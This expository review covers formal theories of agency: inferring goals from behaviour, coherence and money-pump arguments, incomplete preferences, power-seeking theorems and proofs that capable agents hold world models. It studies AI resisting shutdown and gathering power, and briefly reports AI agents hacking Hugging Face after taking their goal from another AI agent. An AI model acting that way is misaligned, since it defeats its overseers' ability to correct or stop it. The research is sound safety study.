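The proposal has several problems, which Kapelko partly acknowledges by calling its formal grounds "rather weak". In its formula, the agent minimises a weighted sum that includes empowerment. Agents are supposed to maximise empowerment, so its weight would have to be negative. Empowerment also can't distinguish the two thermostats, because a switch that reliably makes the room warmer or colder gives 1 bit of control whichever position does the warming. Finally, Kapelko measures a system's agency by comparing the reward function behind its behaviour with that of an ideal agent, which requires first finding the system's reward function.

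### Why behaviour doesn't determine a goal

Suppose we see a thermostat running an air conditioner in a cold room. At least three explanations fit this behaviour. The thermostat may want a warm room and believe that it is controlling a heater. It may want a cold room and know that it is controlling an air conditioner. Or it may want a warm room and know about the air conditioner, but be bad at planning.

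*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. For any policy π, every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

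One might expect Occam's razor to eliminate such contrived explanations, but they are among the simplest. Here are some that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

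A short program can take any correct description of a person, work out the policy and construct each of these, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest correct description. A short program can also reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward, which would redescribe someone who wants to be happy and often succeeds as someone who wants to be miserable and often fails.

A realistic explanation has to include a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody knows how to define "reasonable"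 here. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score has the same problem with its reference machine.

So researchers have to add assumptions that they can't get from behaviour alone. The formal tests of agency all do this. Orseau and colleagues allow only certain goals and random mistakes, and Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that an agent pursues its goal instead of avoiding it, so their score can't distinguish a utility function from its negative. Researchers often assume that people choose better actions more often and make random mistakes, but this fails when the mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that researchers could try to identify. Knowing part of the answer also helps. For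 example, theorems show that if we know an agent's utility function, its behaviour can sometimes reveal its world model.

Another option is to look inside the system, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to observers who see behaviour alone. If we open the thermostat, we find a dial that sets the temperature but no part that registers what is at the other end of the wire, so we can rule out the idea that it knows about the air conditioner. Neural networks have no labelled parts like the dial, so researchers have to look for goals in patterns of internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard describe an attempt by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell whether a model had learned from sparse or dense feedback and treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier depends on its training examples, and it still can't easily distinguish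 a goal from a slightly more specific one.

AI systems sometimes write down their goals. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Levine recounts that investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had taken on their goal from another AI agent, not from a person. Transcripts of this kind will provide less evidence if models keep writing out less of their reasoning.

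## Whether capable agents must act as if they maximise a utility function

Most of the tests for agency describe a system's goal with a utility function. This is a safe choice if every capable agent acts as if it maximised one, as many AI safety researchers have believed. They based this belief on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and on arguments that agents without a utility function waste things they value.

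### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and getting something for certain counts as a lottery too. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
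- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

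Σ p(o) × u(o),

summed over the outcomes o, and is indifferent when the two sums are equal.

The proof also shows how to find u. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can set the utility of coffee at 1 and the utility of water at 0, since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, the utility of tea is 0.7. We can then predict that the agent will choose tea over an even chance of coffee or water.

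People often violate independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example in which someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million or nothing, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½ u($3M). The second requires ⅓ u($3M) > ⅔ u($1M), which is equivalent to ½ u($3M) > u($1M), so no utility function can satisfy both.

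The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate utilities or to want anything in particular. It also doesn't imply that an agent will lose anything by violating an axiom; showing that takes a separate argument.

### How circular preferences cost money

Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige is worth $500. But the professor prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. A corrupt dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 for each swap. The professor agrees to all three and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer. The dean can then start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

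A professor who knew the dean's plan could escape. Accepting B would lead to paying for A again, and the professor prefers C to an A that costs money, so the professor would stop at C.

In Gustafsson's improved version, the dean asks for the money first, offering to go away for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The professor would accept C at the last step. Refusing B therefore means getting C, so the professor would accept B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and the professor prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. So the professor pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

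### From money pumps to predictions about AI

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces the use of coherence arguments in AI safety to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities only by maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a similar argument to explain how we could know anything about how an advanced AI would reason before anyone has built one.

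The argument relies on optimisation. If people can easily see that an AI is wasting resources, a superintelligent AI can see it too, so strong enough training or self-improvement should remove the waste. The AI's choices should then look coherent, meaning that they fit some utility function. Researchers often inferred that such an AI would also gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals, because these things help with almost any goal.

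### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018) points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion doesn't rule out any behaviour. As in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived explanations, any policy perfectly maximises a utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, and it has no use for money or power. Shah was arguing against inferring goal-directedness from intelligence, and people might still build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

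Behaviour that looks like a money pump can still be coherent if outcomes are complete histories of the world. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller may like histories that contain round trips. To call the trip incoherent, we have to assume that the traveller cares only about the state of the world at each moment, and no coherence theorem requires that.

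It would also be a strange requirement, because many ordinary goals concern histories. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment would show whether this had happened, since the records could be lost or false. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. We usually ignore such differences, but an agent could care about them, and sometimes should, because a little information gained on the way can be very valuable. Ngo later lost confidence in the precise definitions behind this argument but still agreed with it in broad terms.

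Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This makes the axioms meaningful again, but we then need a theory of what it is rational to care about, and an AI's preferences might not fit that theory.

A better reason to expect advanced AI to care about outcomes is that developers train it to. Training that rewards an agent for finishing a task will tend to eliminate habits like travelling in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still create some pressure towards goals. This is plausible for a system that already pursues a goal to some extent, because it has a reason to get rid of habits that interfere with that goal. But the prediction depends on how people train the system and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

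### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the claim that agents without a utility function must be open to losses. None of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem includes no claim about losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they show only that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. They place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

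The weak point is completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. An agent with no preference between two things may be indifferent or unable to compare them, and adding a small bonus to one can show which. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg probably won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between the egg and a long-lost wedding album.

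Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give B the same utility as both A and A−, while giving A a higher utility than A−.

Now suppose that the agent has A and can swap it for B, and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it might make both and lose a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by following a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows the rule can swap A for B, but it will then keep B. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. The rule also never makes the agent choose something it likes less, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can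 foresee the offers and its own later choices.

In the discussion under Thornley's essay, a critic objected that coherence theorems do exist, and proved one: if an agent has a price for switching between any two worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding cycles is much less than maximising expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. By the end, the two agreed on the facts about the theorems but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a major error.

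### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson's argument for completeness applies even to cautious agents. Suppose the agent has the egg and has no preference between the egg and the album, even if a dollar or two is added to either. It knows that it will get the following offers in order, and that accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | Result of accepting | What a cautious agent would do |
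|---|---|---|
| 1 | the egg, minus $1 | accept |
| 2 | the egg, minus $2 | either |
| 3 | the album | accept |
| 4 | the album, minus $1 | either |

If it refuses all four, it keeps the egg for free. To see why it doesn't, we start from the end:

1. At offer 4, the agent has no preference between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might accept.
2. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album. So it accepts offer 3.
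3. At offer 2, it is really choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album. It has no preference, so it might accept.
4. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with the egg minus $2, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it pays $1 at the start.

This reasoning assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has passed up. Thornley's rule violates that assumption. Under the rule, an agent that has refused the album won't accept the album minus $1, and one that has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2. So the agent can safely refuse the first offer and end up with the egg or the album at full value.

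Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which the agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this would defeat the argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it does. By offer 4 the agent can no longer get the album without losing $1, so its earlier refusal of that option no longer matters, and taking the album minus $1 doesn't seem irrational.

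That may be right about rationality, but it isn't enough to predict how an advanced AI will behave. The AI could follow Thornley's rule even if rationality doesn't require it, and it would have a good reason to, since the rule prevents losses without going against its preferences. Gustafsson also counts preferences as irrational if they would lead to exploitation in even one possible situation, however unlikely. But training might never remove a weakness that causes no losses in the situations the AI actually encounters.

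### Contracts that fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. The question had become more pressing because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design an AI that accepts being shut down.

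In their example, John and David share a pizza and get several offers to change the topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare either with anchovy. John vetoes changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes changes from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell show that such an improvement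 is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. If no such cases remain, a utility function fits the agent's preferences.

This is a good argument against the veto rule, but the rule fails because it looks only one trade ahead. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they keep the mushroom. If they planned ahead, they could make both trades, because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they wouldn't have to decide how anchovy compares with either. To avoid waste in a complicated series of trades, they may have to act as if they had fixed an exchange rate between John's utility and David's. But they could use a different rate in the next series, so they needn't complete their preferences permanently.

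Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for John and David to ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts. They suggest that this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. But a designer could also choose to leave the preferences incomplete. John and David might also fail to agree on a contract, for example because they expect different offers. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch that someone else should make rigorous, and so far it supports only a pressure towards complete preferences under some conditions.

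### Counting the goals that favour power

Even if an agent maximises a utility function over outcomes, we still need to know whether most such functions would lead it to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) studies this question.

In a simple example, a robot can switch itself off permanently or go to a workshop. From the workshop it can go on to paint, build or repair things, and it then does that one task forever. The robot's objective is its long-run average reward, so only the four final states matter.

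There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, to the four final states. "Off" gets the 0.9 in 6 of them, and one of the three jobs gets it in the other 18. So going to the workshop is the best choice for 75% of these reward functions. With 999 jobs instead of three, it would be the best choice for 99.9%.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over reward functions. If each final state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 0.5. The workshop has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Their general theorem applies when one choice leaves open a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of everything the other choice leaves open. Of all the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the states, at least as many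 then favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

The result depends on what the rewards can distinguish. If they depend only on whether the robot is on or off, switching off is best for half of the arrangements. The tendency to stay on can also disappear for utility functions like Shah's, which depend on every action. Suppose a robot chooses one of two buttons at every step, and the buttons do nothing once it is off. It can press as many different sequences of buttons after a shutdown as it could have without one. If the utility function can reward any sequence equally well, the number of sequences doesn't favour staying on.

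The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A developer who wants the robot to switch itself off can give "off" the highest reward, and an optimal robot will then switch itself off.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real AI systems are not optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that a similar result holds for non-optimal agents if changing their goal can redirect them from one outcome to another. For example, a robot that is more likely to choose final states with higher reward will also usually end up doing one of the three jobs. But this is still a result about most settings of an agent's goal, and training doesn't pick a setting at random.

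Turner has become a prominent critic of applying the 2021 theorem to trained systems. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argues that reward in training mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. A network that has often received reward for tidying a room may have learned to tidy rooms, or to follow some other habit that worked. It need not have learned to seek reward, so we can't predict its behaviour by working out which policy would get the most reward.

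Krakovna and Kramár tried to close this gap in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assume that training gives an agent one of the goals that fit the rewards it received. Many such goals match in the training situations but differ in new ones. If the agent can avoid shutdown in a new situation, the rewards from training may do little to constrain how its goal ranks the outcomes there, and the counting argument applies again. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The proof requires that the network has learned a goal in this sense, and that training doesn't strongly favour the goals for which shutting down is best. Developers would have to check both by studying trained networks.

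## What an agent's success reveals about its internal model

If we know what an agent is trying to do and how well it does it, we can sometimes work out what it must know about its surroundings. A driver who always finds the fastest route across a city, whichever roads are closed, must have something like a map. Several theorems make this idea precise. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of inference with two older ones. Planning uses a goal and a world model to produce a policy, and goal inference uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Here we use a policy and a goal to infer the world model.

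### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which are systems that keep something steady. One of their examples is the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. In their set-up, the regulator's action R and the state S of the rest of the system together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

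H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

as small as possible. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. If a regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could instead always bring about whichever is more common overall. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't one of the best. A best regulator might still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one doesn't, because alternating is a needless complication.

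The regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate it well.

This is a very weak notion of a model, because the function can be constant. Suppose a street is clean on days when someone sweeps it, except during storms, which come on 10% of days. Sweeping every day keeps the street clean 90% of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If nobody ever sweeps, the street is always dirty and the entropy is zero. The regulator with the lowest entropy therefore does nothing, and its inaction counts as a model of the weather. A critic gave a similar example in the discussion under *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, and another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby had only promised regular outcomes, not desirable ones. One can also define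 the outcome so that its entropy falls whenever expected utility rises. This changes only the measure of success, so a regulator that always does the same thing would still count as a model wherever that works best.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, looks for conditions that force a regulator to keep a real model. The regulator first sees some information X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it sees further information Y, and chooses its action using only M and Y. Wentworth makes three assumptions:

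- The regulator always makes the best decision it can.
- M contains as little information as possible.
- Y can present many different problems. For any two different beliefs about the system, there is some Y for which they call for different actions.

Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to the Bayesian probabilities of the system's possible states, given X.

Suppose a dispatcher hears the radio report and leaves a note for the delivery driver who chooses between a bridge and a ring road. If the ring road is always worth 6, the dispatcher only needs to write "bridge" or "ring road". But suppose the ring road can be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the driver finds out its value only on setting off. The bridge is worth 10 times its probability of being open, so the driver needs to know that probability to compare the routes. If two different reports both lead to 75%, the shortest useful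 note doesn't include which one the dispatcher heard.

The limit on memory is essential because without it the dispatcher could copy out the whole report and leave the driver to work out the probability. Readers soon applied the argument to neural networks, with the training data as X, the network's weights as M and each new input as Y. The comparison is natural, but real trained networks don't make perfect decisions or store the smallest possible summary of their training data.

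Others have extended the original theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for regulators that minimise entropy without knowing the full state of their environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can still interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and the observer supplies the interpretation.

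Wentworth proposed a programme of such results in *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021). A selection theorem describes what agents must be like if some process, such as evolution or training, has selected them for doing well in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted to know what kind of thing a goal or a world model is. Coherence theorems define utility over the outcomes of bets, AI researchers often define it over states of the world, and people seem to care about things that exist only in their world models, such as friendship.

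One reviewer compared the programme to the theory of algorithms. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and k comparisons between pairs can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. So any program that sorts ten items by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. A selection theorem could likewise apply to an AI regardless of how developers built it. But the reviewer also doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit the usual picture of one.

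### Finding a causal model from an agent's choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a selection theorem about agents that cope with change. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. It therefore predicts the effects of interventions, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. Richens and Everitt imagine an observer who knows the agent's utility function and watches how the agent acts under many interventions. The agent knows which intervention is in force but has no chance to practise under the new conditions.

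Suppose the agent chooses between two treatments, X and Y, and gets a utility of 1 if the patient recovers. When a hidden variable is 1, X cures 80% of patients and Y cures none. When it is 0, Y cures 60% and X cures none. The observer doesn't know these cure rates but can set the variable to 1 with any probability α. The chance of a cure is then 0.8α with X and 0.6(1 − α) with Y.

| α | Cure rate with X | Cure rate with Y | Best choice |
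|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 48% | Y |
| 0.4 | 32% | 36% | Y |
| 3/7 | 34.3% | 34.3% | either |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | X |

An optimal agent switches from Y to X at α = 3/7. At that point the two treatments must be equally good, so (cure rate of X) × 3/7 = (cure rate of Y) × 4/7, and the observer can conclude that Y is three-quarters as effective as X.

This gives only the ratio of the cure rates, because rates of 40% and 30% would make the agent switch at the same point. To find the actual rates, the observer needs to compare X with something known. The observer can set the hidden variable to 1 with probability q, and otherwise intervene so that Y always works and X always fails. The chance of a cure is then 0.8q with X and 1 − q with Y, so the agent switches at q = 5/9. The observer solves (cure rate of X) × 5/9 = 4/9 and gets 80% for X. The ratio then gives 60% for Y.

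Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this trick for every relevant variable. To find out whether one variable influences another, the observer sets the first to each of its values in turn and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. In almost all decision problems of this type, an agent that chooses optimally under every intervention reveals the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the results but never their average.

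If the agent isn't quite optimal, the recovered model is approximate. For example, if its cure rate can fall up to 7 percentage points short of the best available, it might switch anywhere between α = 0.38 and α = 0.48, so the observer's estimate of the ratio could be anything from 0.61 to 0.92. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may not show up. Richens and Everitt recovered causal models in this way from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, and measured how the errors changed with the agents' regret.

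Records of how often infection and fever occur together fit equally well with infection causing fever and with fever causing infection. An AI system that has learned only from such records is not guaranteed to make good decisions once patients start taking a drug that lowers fever. The theorem also implies that, for a system to be reliably robust to changes like this, its training data and built-in assumptions must determine which way the causation runs.

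An agent that responds well to every possible change obviously has to know how its world works. The theorem adds that an observer who sees only which actions the agent prefers can recover even the relationships between variables the agent never sees. But it applies only to an agent that does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under every mixture of those interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal part of the model. Their proof also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This assumption fits a system that classifies images, but not a robot that moves things around.

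### Agents that can carry out long plans

Richens, Abel and colleagues consider agents that do change their environment. They vary the agent's goals within a single environment, which has finitely many states and unchanging rules. The agent always sees the environment's complete state and can get from any state to any other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences, where a step might be reaching a certain state or getting a certain result from an action. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

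To extract a model, an observer gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press a left-hand button and then get the door to open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a right-hand button and then get it to open more than k times. The probability of at most six openings is 35%, and the probability of at most seven is 62%, so the robot does best to press the right-hand button for every k up to 6 and the left-hand one from 7 upwards. The observer takes the midpoint, 6.5, and divides it by ten to estimate a 65% chance of the door opening. With 100 pushes, the same method gives 69.5%.

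For any action and any possible result with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

When P = 0.5, the bound has these values:

| Depth n | Agent that never falls short (δ = 0) | Agent with a failure rate of 90% (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

So even an agent that does much worse than the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it keeps up that level of success on long enough goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can train an agent to generalise to long tasks without it learning a world model. They infer from this that learning to do a wide range of long tasks in some part of the world is at least as hard as learning how that part works.

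However, the bound is weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001 and the goals have a depth of 101, the bound is 0.0045, which is larger than the probability itself, even for an agent that never falls short. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand accident from an impossible one, and such accidents are often what people worried about safety care about most.

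Agents that only look one step ahead don't need a world model in this sense. To open a door on the next turn, an agent only needs to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can even partly determine these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

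Experiments also tested the method on agents that broke its assumptions. The agents were trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny and had clearly separate states, unlike a city or the internet.

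Handling new goals also takes less knowledge than handling new environments. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. An agent can use the switch for any goal involving the lamp or the fan without knowing whether one of them triggers the other, but it does need to know this if someone might remove the lamp. The 2024 theorem therefore implies that the agent has causal knowledge that the 2025 theorem doesn't guarantee.

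### Average success and incomplete observations

Real agents often act partly at random, do badly at some tasks and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the theorems to such agents by treating predictions as bets. Suppose an event has probability p, the agent bets for or against it, and it bets the wrong way with probability w. If m is the distance between p and 1/2, the fraction of its possible success that the agent loses is

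regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If p = 0.8, then m = 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent that bets the wrong way 10% of the time wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.06/0.8 = 7.5%. Conversely, if the agent's average regret on such bets is 3%, it must bet the wrong way 4% of the time. When p is close to 1/2, a wrong bet barely lowers the chance of winning, so success is only weak evidence of what the agent knows.

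For an agent that sees everything, Nayebi uses bets like the one about the sticky door to bound the average error of the recovered model. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 3%, the average error is at most about 0.06, of which 0.02 comes from the limited number of attempts and 0.04 from the agent's regret. Longer goals reduce only the 0.02. Nayebi's guarantee is weaker than that of Richens and colleagues, whose error bound shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, but it doesn't require the agent to have some success at every goal.

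An agent that can't see everything needs memory to perform well. Suppose a robot faces a closed door. On some days it heard someone unlock the door earlier, and the door will open with probability 0.8. On other days it heard someone lock it, and the probability is 0.2. The door looks the same either way. If the robot's memory is also the same on both kinds of day, it will bet on the door opening with the same probability q each time. Its regret is then 0.75(1 − q) on the first kind of day and 0.75q on the second, which averages 0.375 whatever q is. So if the robot's average regret on these bets is below 0.375, its memory must sometimes differ between the two kinds of day.

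Nayebi also proves that even perfect betting on every simple question, such as whether the door will open, doesn't reveal the actual probabilities. Each bet shows only whether the agent's best guess is above or below 50%. To recover the probabilities, the observer can let the agent choose between winning if the door opens and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the door opens 70% of the time and ten lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent will choose the door over the seven lotteries below 70%, which gives an estimate of 0.7. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this bound to 0.15.

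None of these bets reveals what would have happened to a particular individual. Suppose half of all patients recover, with or without a certain drug. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else ill. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

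Some of Nayebi's interpretations go further than the theorems. If an agent's tasks fall into separate groups, its memory must preserve the distinctions that each group needs. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but one undivided memory could preserve all of them. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) also considers an animal that must remember a nearby predator it can no longer see, because the danger affects where to look for food and which way to go home. Nayebi compares this memory to fear. The theorem shows that a successful agent must remember such conditions when they reverse its best choice. It implies nothing about whether the agent feels anything, and Nayebi does not claim that the agent does.

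### Looking for the model inside

All of these theorems recover a model from what an agent does. As Levine points out about the 2024 theorem, this doesn't tell us how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all. An enormous table that listed the best action for every goal and situation would pass the same tests. An observer could calculate the probability of the door opening from the table, although no entry contains it. Nayebi's result about memory comes closer to describing the inside of an agent, but it only implies that certain histories must leave different traces in the agent's memory. It also applies only to distinctions that affect performance on the given tasks. If no task depends on whether a door is locked, even a perfect agent can ignore the lock.

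Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it stores what it knows. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) did this with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They trained it to predict sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. A perfect predictor would keep track of the probability of each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. The three probabilities add up to one, so we can plot each possible belief as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and repeating this many times produces a fractal.

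Shai and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity after many different sequences, then looked for a two-dimensional view of it that matched the predicted beliefs. They found one that closely resembled the fractal, and a better match went with better predictions. This suggests that the network had learned something close to Bayesian updating just from predicting the next symbol, without being given the hidden states or the rules of the process.

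The result is limited to a small network and a process simple enough for the researchers to calculate the right answer. Finding a pattern in a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it. An earlier experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which Richens and Everitt describe, provides evidence of such use in a different network, which had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers changed this representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that couldn't occur in its training games.

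Follow-up work has examined how transformers calculate their beliefs. Bayesian updating processes a sequence one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes many positions in parallel. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski, Adam Shai and two colleagues found that the first layer of a small transformer performs a restricted, parallel version of the update, and that later layers bring the result closer to the exact answer.

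### Whether two agents' concepts have to match

An observer who recovers an AI system's model has to express it in some set of variables, and the system itself might use different ones. Two systems could make identical predictions using concepts that seem unrelated. This matters to anyone hoping to find out what an AI knows, or to give it a goal in human terms.

Nayebi proves that two agents' memories must match if both agents achieve almost no regret on the same tasks and neither remembers any distinction that the tasks don't require. This means we can translate each memory state of one agent into a memory state of the other. But the translation could be extremely complicated, and real AI systems probably remember a lot that their tasks don't require.

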